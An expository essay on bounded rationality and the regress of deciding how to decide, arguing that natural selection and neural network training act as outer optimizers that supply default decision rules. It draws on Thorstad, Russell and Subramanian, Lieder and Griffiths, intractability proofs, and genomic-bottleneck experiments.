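# Evolution and machine learning as optimizers that pay in advance for deciding how to decide

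## The regress of deciding how to decide, and the idea that an earlier process has paid

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited time, information and computing power make decisions, and how they ought to. It goes back to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, which criticized an economics whose agents always choose the act with the highest expected utility (the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). A real agent has to compute which act that is, and the computation takes time and energy that the agent could use elsewhere. So the agent also has to decide how much to think and by what method, and that decision requires thought too.

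One response to the regress is that the agent rarely has to resolve it, because an earlier process has already tried many ways of deciding and left the agent with one that works well enough. Natural selection is the oldest such process, and neural network training is the newest.

### How much to save, and how to choose a way of choosing

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, uses the example of a person deciding how much money to save for retirement this year. In the simplest description of her problem, D0, the options are sums of money. But she needs some method for choosing a sum. She could save a tenth of her income because people say one should, build a spreadsheet, or pay an adviser. These methods take different amounts of time, effort and money, and some lead to better sums than others, so a fuller description, D1, has to include them among the options. D2 adds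 ways of choosing a method, such as asking a friend or recalling what worked last year, and D3 adds ways of choosing among those. Every step in this series, called the deliberation regress, has the same justification as the first: if the resources used to choose the sum count, so do the resources used to choose the method.

An endless series need not be a practical problem if its later terms shrink to nothing. But Thorstad points out that the effort needed to solve the problem at each level rises rapidly with the level, while the benefit of the added complexity soon falls off. Several theorists, including Barton Lipman, have tried to define the agent's real problem as the limit of the whole series. Thorstad objects that this limit has hardly anything to do with a problem that a person filling in a pension form could be facing.

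### What one more step of thought is worth

The standard tool for deciding when to stop thinking is the value of computation. This is the expected gain in decision quality from one more step of thinking, minus a penalty for the time and computation that step takes. An agent that follows it keeps thinking while some step has positive value, and then acts. James Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good arrived at the idea independently in 1968, and Good was thinking of chess programs. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve this problem perfectly before they act. Computer scientists call deciding how to think metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes reasoning as answering "what should I do?" and metareasoning as answering "how should I decide what to do?".

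The rule is easy to write down but can take a lot of computation to follow. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) analyse an agent that must choose between a sure payoff and a gamble with an unknown chance of success, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. Before choosing, the agent may simulate the gamble any number of times, but each simulation reduces its final payoff by c. They prove that the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c is 0.01.

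To follow the best policy, however, the agent needs to know whether to continue or stop for every record of successes and failures it might meet. Runs of 22 simulations or fewer can produce 276 such records. If c falls tenfold to 0.001, the limit rises to 247 simulations and the number of records to 30,876. (Both counts follow from the bound by arithmetic.) In each case, there are far more decisions to work out than simulations to run. In the smaller case, though, the 276 decisions need working out only once, so somebody could compute them in advance and give the agent a table to look them up in.

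*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes the general point that optimality at one level requires a great deal of computation at the level above. A good reasoner that does no metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, will often reach the same answer as a perfect metareasoner with less computation. Some metareasoning can still do better than either extreme, but an agent cannot calculate the right amount without reasoning at yet another level.

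### Optimizing the program instead of the act

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this regress by changing what should be optimal. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which no program can do except in trivial settings. A type II rational agent, as they read the term, performs the best sequence of computations for each decision. This standard is seldom useful, because finding the best computations often takes longer than solving the original problem. Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to the program as a whole. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and range of environments if no other program that the machine can run does better on average in those environments.

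Some program always meets this standard. For example, only finitely many chess programs fit on a computer with eight megabytes of memory, so at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. The computer can run that program without having searched for it or verified that it is the best. Suppose one of their simplest agents has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield acts of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is at six seconds. The best program runs only the five-second procedure. It doesn't compare procedures while the clock is running, because the designer or a learning algorithm outside the agent has already done so.

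Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this to human psychology. For a given situation, the best heuristic (a simple rule that ignores part of the information) is the one with the highest expected utility of its result minus the expected utility lost in running it. The formula resembles George Stigler's 1961 account of a shopper who weighs the time spent gathering prices against the money saved. Stigler's shopper has to solve the problem himself, but Lieder and Griffiths propose that for most decisions people don't have to, because the problem of finding a good mechanism "has already been solved by evolution", along with learning and cognitive development.

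They are more cautious than the phrase suggests. A separate heuristic for every situation would take too many resources, partly because the agent would have to choose among them, which restarts the regress. Adaptation has limits, so even a well-adapted mind "might have to rely on heuristics for choosing heuristics". They also say it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal.

Bhui, Dorst and colleagues (2026) give the argument its most general form in *The roots of rationality*, a preprint that surveys adaptive behaviour across several disciplines. Models in which agents make the best use of limited thought face the objection that agents must then think about how much to think, and so on. They conclude that the decision system must contain "some inflexible core" that stops the regress. Slower processes can supply that core by setting the priors (the expectations an agent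 starts from), architecture, incentives and norms within which faster processes run. Bhui and colleagues credit the economist Ronald Heiner with the underlying principle that a flexible, adaptive process at a higher level may produce a constraint that is rigid at a lower one.

A finite agent that acts at all has stopped thinking somewhere, and it can't have settled every stopping point by further thought. It is therefore close to a matter of logic that something inflexible must end the regress. The claim that this inflexible part is any good is less secure. It is an empirical claim about the slower process that produced it, since a coin toss would also end the regress. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) doubt that appealing to evolution helps because, they argue, it only relocates the hard computation.

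### Four processes that search in advance

An outer optimizer is any process outside the single decision that tries out ways of deciding and keeps those that score well. It leaves the agent with a default, a way of deciding that the agent applies without working out again whether it is the right one. Simon's satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, can serve as a default. Thorstad gives the example of a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, lies within five miles of the conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. The rule takes minutes to apply, but it will also reject an excellent $100 room six miles away.

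The alternative to using a default is fresh deliberation, which means computing at the moment of decision, on the case at hand, and includes any thought about which method to use. This computation has an online cost, which the agent bears while deciding. The search that produced a default has an offline cost, which falls before the decision arises. Bhui and colleagues include the fastest solution of a Rubik's cube, at 3.05 seconds, among their examples of different timescales. Those three seconds are the online cost, and the time the solver had spent practising is the offline cost.

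To say that an outer optimizer "pays" is only bookkeeping. Natural selection has no budget and no intentions. Its costs fall on the organisms that decided badly and died early or left few offspring, and it works over thousands to millions of years. Bhui and colleagues put selection on the gene that lets adults digest milk at somewhere between 2,000 and 20,000 years. Cultural transmission keeps the practices that people go on copying. That can take a generation or much longer, and the oldest language family in their chart has lasted for 10,000 to 20,000 years. Individual learning fits inside one life, where a chess master's deliberate practice comes to between 10,000 and 50,000 hours. (They treat development as a process of its own, and likewise market selection, in which firms that decide badly lose out to firms that decide better.)

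Training a neural network takes from minutes to months, depending on its size, and the finished network then produces each output with a fixed and much smaller amount of computation. A forum post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, describes training as a search for the settings that give the best approximate answers within fixed computational limits, for instance at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. This is nearly the same as Russell and Subramanian's problem of finding the best program for a given machine, except that the training algorithm takes the place of the designer.

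### When the advance payment is worth it

In this invented example, fresh deliberation uses 10 units of resources per decision and always finds the best act. Applying a default uses none, but on average the acts it picks are worth 2 units less than the best, as with the traveller's second-rate hotel room. The search that found the default used 10,000 units.

Each use of the default then saves 10 − 2 = 8 units, so it takes 10,000 / 8 = 1,250 uses to recover the 10,000 units the search took. An animal that faces the choice three times a day reaches that number in about fourteen months. If a thousand animals inherit the same default, they reach it together before any of them has used it more than twice. Far more offline computation is therefore worthwhile when its results can be copied, through genes, imitation or duplicate files, than when only a single agent will use them.

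So far every case has been one for which the default is suited. Now let a share q of cases be unfamiliar, and let the default lose 50 units in each of those. Its average loss becomes 2(1 − q) + 50q, or 2 + 48q. That stays below the 10 units of constant deliberation only while q is below 8/48, which is 1/6. Well before that point the search takes much longer to earn back its cost:

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Average loss per use | Saving per use | Uses needed to recover 10,000 |
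|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1,250 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 5.6 | about 1,790 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3,125 |
| 15% | 9.2 | 0.8 | 12,500 |
| 16.7% (1/6) | 10.0 | 0 | never |

An agent that already has the default can ignore the last column, because the search is over and only the comparison with 10 matters. The column matters for judging whether such a search was worth running.

If the default loses 500 units in an unfamiliar case instead of 50, the threshold falls from one case in six to about one in sixty. The threshold rises if fresh deliberation is fallible, as it surely is. Suppose that deliberation still uses 10 units but also picks acts that fall short by 5 on average. The default is then better as long as its average loss is below 15, which holds until about 27% of cases are unfamiliar.

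The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot tell which cases are unfamiliar. If it could tell without extra computation, it would think afresh only in those cases and do better than by always or never thinking afresh, but telling them apart takes computation too.

The value of q depends on how closely the present cases resemble the ones on which the search ran. Bhui and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that any assumption an algorithm relies on will mislead it in some environment. So no default has a q of zero in every environment. Russell and Subramanian's guarantees for learned programs hold only if the environment keeps producing cases with the same frequencies as before, a condition they call too restrictive.

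## Does an outside optimizer end the regress or only move it?

The case for saying that an outer optimizer ends the regress depends on a difference between agents and the processes that shape them. Agents can deliberate about how to decide, and natural selection does no deliberating. Animals differ in how they decide, some leave more offspring than others, and the inherited ways of deciding that go with more offspring become common. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, is just as mechanical. It calculates how the network's error would change if each of its numerical settings rose slightly, moves every setting a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Neither process involves a comparison between itself and rival procedures. The argument then has four steps:

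1. An agent meets the regress because it chooses its method by a further act of choosing.
2. Selection and gradient descent produce ways of deciding without choosing the procedure by which they do so.
3. The series therefore needs no further choice above them, and it ends.
4. An agent that got its way of deciding from such a process can use it without deliberating about it first.

Even if an outside optimizer gives an agent a decision procedure, it doesn't follow that the agent is rational to use it. A cause is enough to explain why the agent stops deliberating, but whether stopping is rational for the agent is a normative question, which calls for a reason. For example, falling asleep over a pension form explains why someone stopped deliberating, but it doesn't show that stopping was rational.

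The four steps explain how an agent can stop, but critics dispute Lieder and Griffiths's further claim that the outer optimizer has found a good mechanism. They doubt that the optimizer could do the computation or that it had the information it needed.

### Finding a good mind as a computational problem

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three theories in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, all of which hold that evolution has given people minds that perform only feasible computations. The first is Lieder and Griffiths's resource rationality. The second is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's adaptive toolbox, which holds that people use simple heuristics suited to particular environments, choose among them with another simple heuristic, and aim only to do well enough. The third is massive modularity, which holds that the mind consists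 entirely of specialized modules, such as one for detecting cheats in social exchange, and that each module uses only a limited part of the available information.

All three leave evolution with a task of the same form, which Rich and colleagues call architecture adaptation. Its inputs are:

- a set S of situations that matter to the agent, a set R of possible representations of them, and a set A of actions
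- a perception function p, which assigns a representation to each situation and may assign the same one to several
- an evaluation function m, which scores what the agent does in a situation from 0 (as bad as possible) to 1 (as good as possible)
- a class of permitted architectures, each made up of one or more functions from representations to actions, and each with a cost
- two thresholds, a minimum average score v_min, which must be above 0, and a maximum cost d_max

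The output is an architecture C from the permitted class for which

average over all s in S of m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v_min, and cost(C) ≤ d_max.

Suppose an animal meets four situations, and a candidate architecture leads to acts that score 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The average is 0.6, so the architecture passes if v_min is 0.5 and fails if v_min is 0.7. If v_min is set to the highest attainable average, only the best possible architecture passes. With a lower v_min, an architecture only has to be good enough, which is all that toolbox theorists claim of the mind.

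The theories differ in which architectures they permit. A toolbox is a single function that ignores all but a few of the bits in a representation, and its running time may grow only slowly with the number of tools. A modular mind has several functions, each of which ignores all but a few bits, although together they may use every bit. Rich and colleagues also cap the number of modules at a third of the number of situations, because otherwise evolution could supply a module for nearly every situation, and the mind would be a huge look-up table. A resource-rational mind is again a single function, but its architectures carry different penalties for the resources they use, while in the other theories this penalty is zero. All of the theories treat perception as fixed and attach no penalty to it. Having to evolve perception as well could not make the task easier.

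### The proof by translation

Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by translating another hard problem into it. Rich and colleagues illustrate this with a parent who has to schedule meetings, shopping and dental appointments, and a child who colours maps with three crayons so that no neighbouring areas match. If the parent could easily turn any scheduling problem into a map, and any correct colouring back into a schedule, the parent could get a schedule by having the child colour the map. So if scheduling is hard, colouring maps must be hard too. Such translations exist, and both problems are hard.

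The hardness argument for architecture adaptation starts from a problem called Exact Cover by 3-Sets. Given a set of things and a list of groups of three drawn from it, the task is to pick groups so that everything belongs to exactly one. For example, suppose 30 hikers have three-person tents, and the organizer has a list of 100 trios who would share one. She needs to know whether she can choose ten trios so that every hiker sleeps in exactly one tent. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten trios from 100, but a large number of candidates doesn't make a problem hard by itself. A list of 100 names has vastly more possible orderings, and a computer sorts it in an instant because sorting has a shortcut that always works. Nobody has found such a shortcut for choosing the trios. The problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer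 can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

Rich and colleagues prove that Exact Cover by 3-Sets can be translated into architecture adaptation in polynomial time. A fast general method for finding well-adapted minds would therefore also solve Exact Cover by 3-Sets quickly. They prove this for some class of architectures in their first theorem, and for toolboxes, modular minds and resource-rational minds in the next three.

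Their fifth theorem shows that the classical maximizer of expected utility, unlike minds that are easy to run, is easy to find. One short program can generate every combination of actions and possible situations, go through them all and return the best action. The program's length is the same however complicated the world is, so evolution would only have to supply that one program. But running it takes so much computation that it is practically impossible. Rich and colleagues don't infer that people are classical maximizers, and they allow that other obstacles could have kept such a mind from evolving. They argue that the three rival theories have not avoided the intractability for which their proponents criticize the classical one.

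### How much a worst-case result can show

Their theorems concern the worst case. If NP-hard problems are as hard as most researchers believe, no process with reasonable resources can reliably find a good architecture for every combination of situations, actions and scores. This undermines any explanation that assumes evolution would produce a good mind as a matter of course. Anyone who offers such an explanation also has to say what about our world made a good mind possible to find.

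The theorems are much weaker evidence that evolution failed. Our ancestors faced only one collection of situations, and hard problems have many easy cases. For example, if some hiker appears in none of the 100 trios, the organizer knows at once that there is no solution. Hardness also describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, so it tells us little about a problem of one given size, especially when large populations have had millions of years to search. And selection favors a way of deciding that does better than the alternatives in the population, even if all of them fall short of any v_min a theorist would call rational.

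Rich and colleagues answer a related objection, that evolution is not deterministic, perfect or goal-directed. They already treat evolution as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection, and they argue that random search cannot exceed the limits of tractable deterministic computation. They argue that adding cultural evolution, or any other partly random or partly purposeful process, doesn't lift the limit either. Their argument also allows for imperfection through v_min. This answers the claim that randomness or low standards make the general problem easy, but not the objection that selection may never have needed to solve the general problem.

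They come close to that point when they speculate about a solution. They doubt that evolution made all of cognition tractable, and think it more plausible that evolution solved part of the problem and left minds able to configure their own strategies. They add that the world must also be "friendly" in some way, perhaps to both minds and evolution, in that it tends to present solvable tasks. They admit that this is not yet an explanation. To make it one, someone would have to identify the features of an environment that make good defaults easy to find, and show that our ancestors' environment had them.

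### What the optimizer would have to know

Unlimited computing power would not make up for an optimizer's lack of information. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford make this point in *Multiple conceptions of resource rationality*, a 2020 commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They object that Lieder and Griffiths's theory defines an optimum and supposes, "without saying how", that evolution, development and learning have reached it. Recognizing the best mechanism for an environment requires knowing how often different things happen there, and no finite amount of experience settles that with certainty. This lack of information may limit how good a mechanism can become even after unlimited learning, and it matters more if the environment is changing.

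Ma and Woodford also criticize such theories for often leaving the timescale of the optimization unspecified. People can shift their attention within seconds as rewards change, whereas the way the senses encode the world is supposed to fit statistical patterns that change far more slowly. Anyone who attributes the optimization to an earlier process has to identify one that had enough time and enough cases to do it. Ma and Woodford regard these issues as challenges for the theory but do not think they invalidate it.

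Lieder and Griffiths had already made some allowance for the problem. Their strictest definition of a good heuristic refers to the true environment, while a looser one refers only to what the agent has learned about it through experience and evolutionary adaptation. The looser standard is more believable but much harder to test. In another commentary, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev points out that applying it would require a quantitative description of every environment a person has experienced, as well as the ancestral environments that influenced how the brain develops. He also warns that researchers who can keep revising the mental limits they assume can make most behaviour look close to rational.

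Rahnev still accepts that people's behaviour often roughly fits their limits. Nearly everyone sprints 60 metres and jogs 1,000, though the jogger is unlikely to run at exactly the best pace. This rough fit is enough to explain how people can stop deliberating and usually do all right, but it would not support the stronger claim that evolution has solved the problem of how to decide.

### Whether stopping is rational

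If selection or learning did find a good default, is the agent rational to rely on it? Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource-rational analysis as a method for studying the mind but finds it unconvincing as a standard of how people ought to think. Part of the trouble is that, as Ma and Woodford observe, "rational" can describe either the outcome of conscious reasoning or any efficient solution to a problem, however it came about.

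Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the regress problem proper to be the normative question of what would make it rational to stop at some finite point. Epistemology has an older regress with the same structure, in which every belief that justifies another seems to need its own justification. Foundationalists say the chain ends in beliefs that need none, and coherentists say beliefs justify one another as parts of a coherent set. Infinitists accept an endless chain. On one version of infinitism, it doesn't matter that nobody could recite such a chain, because each belief can justify the next even if the person never brings it to mind.

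This last idea matters for defaults because it allows something to be a reason for an agent even if it doesn't appear in the agent's own reasoning. Externalists about rationality accept such reasons, while internalists require reasons that are accessible to the agent. For an externalist, a bird that follows a reliable rule for leaving a feeding site could be acting rationally even though it knows nothing about the rule's reliability. An internalist would say that the rule causes helpful behavior but gives the bird no reason for it. Lin concludes that deliberation has to end after finitely many steps, and that stopping is justified once deliberating further about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts.

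If reliability is what counts, the history of a default matters only indirectly. Suppose two travellers book hotels in the same city by the same rule, which one learned through years of trial and error and the other picked at random. The rule is equally reliable for both, so an externalist who judges by reliability has to judge them alike. The first traveller has better evidence that the rule works, but the same history could stop being good evidence if the city changed.

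The alternative is to judge an act by the process that produced it. Thorstad calls this the way of indirection and traces it to Herbert Simon, who considered behaviour procedurally rational if it resulted from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad rejects it using a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many intelligent people say ten cents because they quickly read "$1.00 more than" as "$1.00" and subtract. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents.

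Experiments suggest that people who make this mistake often know they might be wrong. They may also have a sound policy about when to check. Checking every quick answer would prevent this error but waste effort in the many cases where the quick answer is right, so any sensible policy lets some errors through. Thorstad therefore judges action, reasoning and the management of reasoning separately. Someone who bets that the ball costs ten cents has acted and reasoned irrationally, but may have managed their reasoning rationally.

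Thorstad's reply to the regress follows the same pattern. Each level is a separate decision problem, and an agent doesn't have to solve them all at once. People face only the first few, because they can't act on considerations from much higher levels, or can't do so in a way that counts as a choice. On some levels the best option may be to do nothing, since twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worthwhile. People also don't need a theory of their own thinking to manage their deliberation. According to a view Thorstad describes as increasingly popular, they rely largely on feelings that arise as they deliberate. He rejects the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion that an agent should at some level stop and satisfice, because nothing guarantees that an act chosen this way will be satisfactory. Satisficing also requires the agent to set a standard,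 an order of search and a rule for revising the standard, and she could deliberate about each of these.

If Thorstad is right, rational agents did not need an outer optimizer to escape the regress. Selection and learning may still explain why people have feelings that prompt them to think again, and why they can think about their own thinking only a few levels deep. But whether a default is a rational way to deliberate depends on how it compares with the agent's alternatives, and a long evolutionary history doesn't settle that.

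### The designer's version of the regress

With neural networks, the question of how to decide moves up a level, to the people who choose the training procedure. Each input of architecture adaptation has a counterpart that the designer must choose: the family of networks to search, the training examples, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and the amount of computation to use. A trained network can answer without first evaluating whether gradient descent was the right way to produce it, but its designers could have considered that question. The break-even calculation for defaults took the resources used by the search as given, whereas a designer has to decide how long to search.

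A program can make some of these choices by training many networks with different numbers of layers or sizes of adjustment step and keeping the best. But somebody must choose which values it tries, how many networks it trains and how it compares them, and choosing those settings by trial takes even more computation. Suppose that one training run takes 100 processor-hours and each search tries 20 candidates. One search then takes 2,000 hours, comparing 20 ways of searching takes 40,000, and adding another level takes 800,000. Designers can avoid most of this computation by testing on small networks first, but then they have to decide how small a network can be before its results no longer apply to the large one.

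The goal of learning can also be found by search. In their commentary on resource rationality, Lewis and Howes describe work on optimal rewards, in which researchers look for the internal reward that a limited learning agent should pursue to do as well as possible on an outside measure of fitness. The designer no longer has to write the reward by hand but still has to choose the measure of fitness and the method of search.

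In practice, designers stop after a level or two. They copy settings that worked in earlier systems, follow a hunch or run out of money. They could have deliberated further, so the normative question applies to them directly, and judging the levels separately gives sensible answers here too. A designer may have been right not to run another search even if the resulting network decides badly. The habits designers rely on to decide when to stop are also defaults, learned from teachers, colleagues and their own failed experiments. Those habits depend on abilities that natural selection produced. Selection has something like settings of its own, such as the mutation rate and the population size, but they are facts about the organisms and their surroundings, and nobody had to choose them.

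## How natural selection builds a decision rule

Suppose the birds in a large population feed on berry bushes and differ in one inherited rule. A tenth of them leave a bush as soon as berries become slow to find, and the rest stay until it is bare. The early leavers eat better and raise two chicks for every one the others raise, and the chicks inherit their parents' rule. More birds therefore leave early in the next generation, although no bird has compared the two rules.

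Biologists describe such changes with the replicator equation. In the version that advances one generation at a time, it reads

x_i′ = x_i · f_i / f̄

where x_i is the share of the population that follows rule i, x_i′ is that share in the next generation, f_i is the rule's fitness (the average number of offspring per follower), and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The early leavers have a share of 0.10 and a fitness of 2, and the others have a fitness of 1. Average fitness is 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.10, so the early leavers' share rises to 0.20 / 1.10, or 0.18. Their odds double every generation, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9. After ten generations the odds are 1,024:9, and more than 99% of the birds leave early.

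### Selection and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis H_i in the light of evidence E:

P(H_i | E) = P(H_i) · P(E | H_i) / P(E)

The prior, P(H_i), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood, P(E | H_i), is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the average likelihood over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. This is the replicator equation with different labels:

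| Selection | Inference |
|---|---|
| Share of a rule before selection | Prior |
| Fitness of the rule | Likelihood |
| Average fitness | Overall probability of the evidence |
| Share of the rule after selection | Revised probability |

*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) recounts that Harper and Shalizi noticed the match independently in 2009. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, then sees a test result that is twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The doctor should now think the chance is 18%, by the same arithmetic as for the birds. A fitness of 2 cannot be a probability, so *Redefining Fitness* (2025) defines fitness as the likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends only on the environment. That factor is the same for every type, so it cancels out, and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 also bring the early leavers'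 share to 18%.

The match matters for the regress because the population ends up with the result of a Bayesian calculation that nobody has done. A statistician with thousands of hypotheses may find P(E) very laborious to compute, but no bird has to compute its counterpart, average fitness, which is in the equation only because shares must add up to one.

The match is exact only under restrictive conditions. Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), sets it out for large populations in which selection is the only source of change and a type's fitness doesn't depend on how common the type is. Real populations depart from this in several ways:

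- Mutation and sex create new combinations of genes. Without them, a rule with a share of zero would stay at zero however good it was, just as a Bayesian can never come to believe a hypothesis with a prior of zero. But mutation also miscopies good rules.
- Real populations are finite, so luck matters. If a single bird carries a new rule that yields two chicks on average, and the number varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), there is a 14% chance that it has no chicks and the rule disappears. Bhui and colleagues note that one standard model of selection in finite populations corresponds to the particle filter, a method that approximates Bayesian updating with a limited sample of hypotheses.
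- Fitness often depends on what others do. If early leavers crowd the remaining bushes, their advantage shrinks as they spread. Harper therefore treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009). The probability of a test result, given a disease, doesn't change with the number of doctors who suspect that disease.

Even an exact match doesn't show that selection is a kind of reasoning. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* points out that the replicator equation describes any proportional growth in which the shares add up to one. If two savings accounts pay different interest rates, the share of the money in each account follows the same equation, but nobody would say that the money had learned which account was better. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) interprets a share more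 modestly, as the probability that a given individual belongs to a type. On this reading, a share of 99% means that a given bird has a 99% chance of following the rule, not that the rule has a 99% chance of being the best one. Bhui and colleagues also observe that selection need not favour accurate perception if misperceiving the world leads to more offspring.

### How fast selection can add information

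In the continuous-time version of the equation, the logarithm of a rule's share grows at a rate equal to the rule's fitness minus the average fitness. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) interprets this as the rate at which evidence for the rule accumulates. With base-2 logarithms, the growth is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the share. The early leavers gained 0.86 bits in their first generation. Going from a tenth of the population to nearly all of it takes 3.3 bits.

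The death rate sets a ceiling. Suppose that rules differ only in how many of the young survive to breed, and that half of all the young survive. A rule whose followers all survive can then double its share and do no better, so it gains at most one bit per generation. If only one in sixteen survives, the ceiling is four bits. A rule that starts with one carrier in about a million needs 20 doublings to take over, which means at least 20 generations in the first case and five in the second. (This is simple arithmetic for rules that offspring inherit whole. Sex breaks genomes up and recombines them, so the ceiling doesn't carry over directly to sexual species.)

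### The genomic bottleneck

A genome can also hold only a limited amount of information. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them learn very quickly. But a brain's wiring is far too complex for the genome to specify in full, so the genome must contain a compressed version of it. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck.

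*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the capacity of genomes with the information needed to describe a brain's wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits, or a few times that if it included the strength of each connection. The worm's genome can hold up to 200 million bits, which is more than enough. The human genome holds about a billion bits, but a full description of the cortex, with its 10 billion neurons, would take at least 10^15, so the genome is too small by a factor of 100,000 to a million.

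A genome can avoid this problem by storing rules for making connections instead of a list of connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. But simple rules produce repeated patterns, and it is hard to see how they could encode a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's innate fear of the smell of foxes.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether compact rules can produce networks that do a specific task. They gave every neuron in a network a binary label. A second, much smaller network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair rebuilt the whole of the large network. They trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle, 500 times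 in the case of handwritten digits. Then they tested how well the rebuilt network did with no further training:

| Task | Parameters in the full network | Compression | Accuracy with no further training | Accuracy of the full network after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs, ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

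A network with random connections scores 10% on both tasks. Shuffling the generated connections for the digit task also reduced accuracy to 10%, so the small network had captured more than the overall mix of strong and weak connections. On a video game about shooting down enemy ships, initial performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

Compression sometimes helped networks adapt to new conditions. When networks learned to make a simulated cheetah run, those that started from random connections often earned the reward in odd ways, such as tumbling on the head or sliding on the back. Networks rebuilt from a compressed version ran normally. After the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks also did badly at first, but they recovered much faster than the uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn their odd movements. However, a network compressed on handwritten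 digits learned to recognize clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from scratch.

These results show that working networks with very short descriptions exist, at least for tasks like these. They are weaker evidence about brains, because the compression falls well short of the factor of 100,000 or more that the cortex would need, and because the training method wrote what the large network had learned back into its "genome", which animals can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles Lamarck's discredited theory that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives. They used gradient descent for both the inner and the outer loop, so the experiment doesn't show how long natural selection would take to find such a genome.

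### When an inherited rule beats learning

An animal that inherits a good rule avoids a dangerous period of learning. In a model by Shuvaev and colleagues, an animal survives each time step with probability 1 − α(1 − c), where c is how often it acts correctly and α is how much the behaviour matters for survival. If α is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time survives a step with probability 0.994, compared with 0.91 for one that is right 10% of the time. Within several dozen generations of their simulation, animals with good innate performance displaced those that started from scratch. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that this doesn't explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long.

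Whether learning beats an inherited rule depends on how often the best action changes and how reliable experience is. Suppose an animal has two actions to choose from. Let f be the chance that its ancestors' best action is still best in its lifetime, and let r be the chance that a single experience points to the action that is best now. An animal that follows the inherited rule is right with probability f, and one that follows its experience is right with probability r, so learning is better if r is greater than f. If r is 0.8, the inherited rule is better when f is 0.9 and learning is better when f is 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the same threshold, since an animal with a prior of f on the inherited action should switch after one contrary experience only if r is greater than f.

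More experience helps, provided that the best action stays the same throughout the animal's life. An animal that follows the majority of five independent experiences, each with r = 0.8, is right 94% of the time, which beats an inherited rule with f = 0.9. But if the best action changes so often that past experience doesn't help predict it, r falls to 0.5 and learning is no better than guessing. Learning therefore suits surroundings that change between lifetimes, or slowly enough within one for experience to stay useful. Bhui and colleagues add that where conditions differ between generations but hold steady within a lifetime, an organism can use cues early in development to settle its traits for good. For example, infants lose their sensitivity to the speech sounds of other languages in their first year, because the language around them has usually stayed the same for life.

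Theorists largely agree that the predictability and timescale of change determine when learning evolves (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019, *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*). This is hard to test by comparing species, because the comparison rests on assumptions about their evolutionary past that often cannot be verified. Dunlap and Stephens observed in 2009 that scientists knew a great deal about how animals learn but had few hard facts about how learning evolves (*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*).

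An alternative is to breed animals for many generations in controlled environments. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, did this with fruit flies. Her first experiment varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how fixed the best action was. After 30 generations, whether learning had evolved depended on the interaction of the two. We would expect this from the comparison of r with f, since the outcome depends on both values.

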